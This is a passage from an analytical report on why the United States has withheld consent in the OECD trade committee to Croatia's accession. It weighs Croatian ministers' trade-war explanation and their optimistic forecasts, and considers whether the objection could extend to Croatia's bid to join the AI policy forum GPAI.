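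Economy minister Ante Šušnjar said much the same on television that evening. He said the "blockade, or whatever you call it" came from geopolitical relations between the EU and the US, not from bilateral ones. tportal's *Što stoji iza odluke o blokadi hrvatskog ulaska u OECD?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he was in daily contact with American partners and trying to keep the trade war from affecting Croatia's accession. The trade war had by then been affecting the accession for well over a year.

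There is a good argument for the government's explanation. The United States was withholding consent from three countries with rather different records, and what they obviously share is EU membership. Brussels Signal describes Romania's budget deficit as the central argument against its membership. Croatia does not share that weakness, at least by its finance minister's account of falling public debt and growth of 3.4 per cent in 2025. If the United States were judging the candidates one by one, it would be surprising for it to withhold consent from all three.

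A comparison with the candidates outside the EU would be a stronger test. If the United States had consented in the trade committee to candidates such as Brazil or Peru while refusing the three EU countries, it would be hard to deny that the trade dispute was the cause. But the candidates outside the EU may not have reached that stage, and Aleksandrov spoke only about the EU countries.

The government also has an interest in this explanation, because it puts the cause of the delay outside Croatia. The explanation could still be right, and Bulgaria's ambassador confirmed the central fact, though his country has the same interest. The claim that Croatia has met all the technical criteria is weaker, because a dispute in the trade committee does not explain why at least three other committees had not finished either.

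### What Washington has said

The public explanations come from the candidates' side, and it is unclear whether the US government has given its own. USTR's *Ambassador Greer to Travel to France for the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting* (2026) announced that Greer would attend the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris on 3 and 4 June and would also meet foreign counterparts to discuss "fair, balanced, and reciprocal trade with the United States". It did not mention Croatia or the admission of new members.

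A travel notice of a few lines would not normally cover such matters, so the omission means little. The notice does fit the Croatian account in one respect, since it presents trade as Greer's business at the OECD. The visit also gave Croatia's government an obvious chance to raise the problem in person with the responsible American official. Whether or not it did, the objection remained six months later.

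The United States has not explained its objection, so nobody outside the talks can say what would end it. Washington may want a particular trade concession from the EU, and Croatia could then do little except lobby in Brussels. It may also be withholding consent to apply pressure without making a specific demand. Oslobođenje reported that people had expected better relations between Washington and Brussels to end the block, but that this had not happened. This suggests that poor relations are not the only reason for the objection.

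Croatia has tried to stay on good terms with the Americans. In 2025 the government said the vote would take place "when conditions allow" and noted that it had already resolved similar situations during accession. It signed an American-led statement on AI in September 2026, and in December it again stressed its partnership and talks with the United States. The trade committee had still not voted by 8 December.

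### The ministers' forecasts

Croatian ministers kept predicting entry in 2026 long after they knew about the objection. In December 2025, HRT quoted Šušnjar as saying that OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann was convinced Croatia would be a full member in 2026, because it had fulfilled "all the necessary prerequisites". The following month, Cormann presented the OECD's second economic survey of Croatia at a special cabinet session in Zagreb. The Croatian Government's *Thanks to the strong commitment of the Government* described the survey as a major step in the accession process, which the government expected to complete that year.

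Entry in 2026 depended on the United States changing its position, and a minister who forecast it without mentioning that condition gave the public too hopeful a picture. The forecasts were not absurd, though, because a trade dispute can end quickly, and the government had publicly acknowledged the postponed vote.

The finance minister, Tomislav Ćorić, was still optimistic on 7 December 2026, the day before the government confirmed the block. According to Kušec's *Ćorić* (2026), the minister told the Economist Croatia Summit in Zagreb that Croatia had done the technical part of accession at the highest level and that he expected positive final assessments. He also expected the committees to finish by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to 24sata's *SAD blokira ulazak Hrvatske u OECD zbog trgovinskog spora* (2026).

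For that to happen, at least four committees would have to finish within a few months, though only one finished in the previous twelve. This is possible if most of the remaining work is a formality and several committees are about to meet. The trade committee is the exception, because its timetable depends on the US government. Even if all 25 committees finished by early 2027, the OECD Council, where the United States also has a seat, would still have to decide on Croatia's membership.

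The political damage a delay would cause may explain some of the optimism. In 2023 Croatia adopted the euro and joined the Schengen area, where people travel between countries without passport checks. Ćorić called the OECD the last on the list of international organisations that Croatia wants to join.

### What one member's objection can do

Under the consensus rule, a member that is not ready to agree can block Croatia without voting against it, by leaving the matter open. This seems to have happened in the trade committee, which postponed its vote and did not reject Croatia. A postponement has the same effect as a rejection while the objection lasts, but it is easier to undo because the committee would not have to reverse a decision and Croatia would not have to apply again.

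The other members cannot outvote the one that objects, but they can put pressure on it. EU countries might reasonably see the objection as their problem as well as Croatia's.

The decision on GPAI membership is formally separate, so an objection in the OECD's trade committee has no effect on a GPAI application. A government that wanted to block both of Croatia's applications would have to object to each one.

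There is no public evidence that the United States has objected to Croatia joining GPAI, and there are some reasons to doubt that it would. According to the Croatian account, USTR is withholding consent over trade, which GPAI does not deal with. The ministers responsible for digital development in Singapore and for science and ICT in Korea chaired the GPAI Council in February. Keeping Croatia out of a forum on AI policy would also give the United States much less influence over the EU than keeping three member states out of the OECD. Malta's admission during the dispute is another reason for doubt.

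Croatia's absence from the July list is poor evidence of an American veto, because an unsent letter or an unfinished form would explain it just as well. An objection is still possible. A government that uses its consent as leverage could do so in any body where it has a seat, and GPAI's members might discuss an application for months without outsiders learning who had doubts.

Joining GPAI would not remove the obstacle at the OECD either. It might help Croatia with the Digital Policy Committee, but not with the trade committee.
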